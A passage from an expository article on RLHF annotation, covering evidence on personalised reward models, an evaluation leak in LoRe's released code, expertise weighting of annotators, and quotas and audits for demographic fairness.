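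Tests on real people have been less encouraging. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. It uses PRISM and Community Alignment, from which it takes 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. On Community Alignment, the shared part predicted new answers about 67% of the time, compared with 64% for the original reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within the noise. On PRISM, a reward fitted to one person predicted that person's answers no better than a reward fitted to someone else.

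The method can find personal differences when they are large. In a synthetic population where users often wanted opposite things, a user's own reward predicted 91% of answers, while a shared reward predicted 52%. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposing preferences in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They also found that LoRe's published accuracies were inflated because the released code formatted rejected replies differently from chosen ones, so a model could identify the rejected ones by their brackets and quotation marks. Fixing this cut accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

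This result limits how common strong, stable disagreement can be in these datasets, but only loosely for small groups. If one person in ten had the opposite preference on 30% of pairs, a personal part that captured this perfectly would add about 2.4 points of accuracy, which the experiment would have detected. If they differed on only 3% of pairs, the gain would be 0.24 points, about the size of the noise. A minority with different views on a few sensitive topics could therefore exist without a detectable effect on average accuracy. The model might also be unable to represent the differences.

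### When expertise should count for more

When a question has a factual answer, giving everyone an equal vote can reduce accuracy. If nine laypeople are each right 60% of the time about a drug dose and err independently, their majority is right 73% of the time. One pharmacist who is right 95% of the time does much better, and counting the pharmacist as one vote among ten would waste most of that knowledge.

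*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* explains why this argument doesn't extend to every query. When annotators provide evidence about a fact, developers should choose them for their knowledge and may exclude people who lack it. When annotators instead have authority to decide on behalf of a population, developers should choose them to represent it, and shouldn't judge quality by how much they agree. The paper recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing annotators differently for each. In the health example, pharmacists would judge whether the dose is right and a representative sample of patients would judge the tone. Estimating β doesn't determine how much tone should count against accuracy, so someone still has to decide that.

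Freedman and colleagues acknowledge in the ATS paper that β could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, in which case a selector would ask some groups too rarely and lose their perspectives. They offer no data on how often this happens, but research cited by Ivey and colleagues suggests that it could. In that research, conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. An estimate of β based on agreement would then partly measure whether a person's politics match those of the pool, so the same person could seem to be an expert in one pool and to be guessing in another.

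Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how often people contradicted themselves. This suggests that an estimate of expertise based on consistency across repeated questions would reflect annotators' backgrounds less than one based on agreement with others. However, small effects remain possible, and the study covered only harm ratings.

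Freedman and colleagues also worry that prices could reinforce inequality if experts cost more because they belong to privileged groups. How this would affect who gets asked is unclear, since a selector that takes cost into account picks expensive people less often.

### Limits on who is asked, and audits

Freedman and colleagues propose auditing the β estimates for demographic bias and putting fairness constraints on how queries are allocated, but they don't specify or test either remedy.

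The simplest constraint would be a quota, such as sending at least 10% of queries to a certain group. On its own, this would give the tenth annotator more questions, but at β = 0 their answers would still have no effect on the reward model. A minimum β would give the answers some effect, but would still treat them as poor measurements of the majority's preference. Treating them as the annotator's own preferences requires a model that allows the group or the person a different reward.

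A quota preserves the data that a developer would need to fit such a model later. About 100 answers to one type of query would be enough to estimate the group's rate of preference with a standard error of 5 percentage points or less. Quotas make less sense for factual queries, where they could require a developer to pay for guesses. They also protect only the groups that someone thought to list, and they require developers to collect personal data about annotators.

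An audit that compares average β between groups is easy to run but hard to interpret. A lower average could reflect less skill, different values or harder queries, and the β estimates alone cannot show which. The audit becomes informative when it also measures how often annotators repeat their own answers and how well they do on factual questions. Someone who agrees with the majority 66% of the time but does as well as everyone else on both measures probably has different values, and a developer should not lower their β.

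With 200 answers from a group, the standard error on a 66% agreement rate is about 3 points, small enough to detect a shortfall from 90% easily. But a selector that has already stopped sending queries to the group will not collect those 200 answers. The developer therefore needs to assign the audit's queries at random, either before selection begins or by setting aside a small share of queries throughout.
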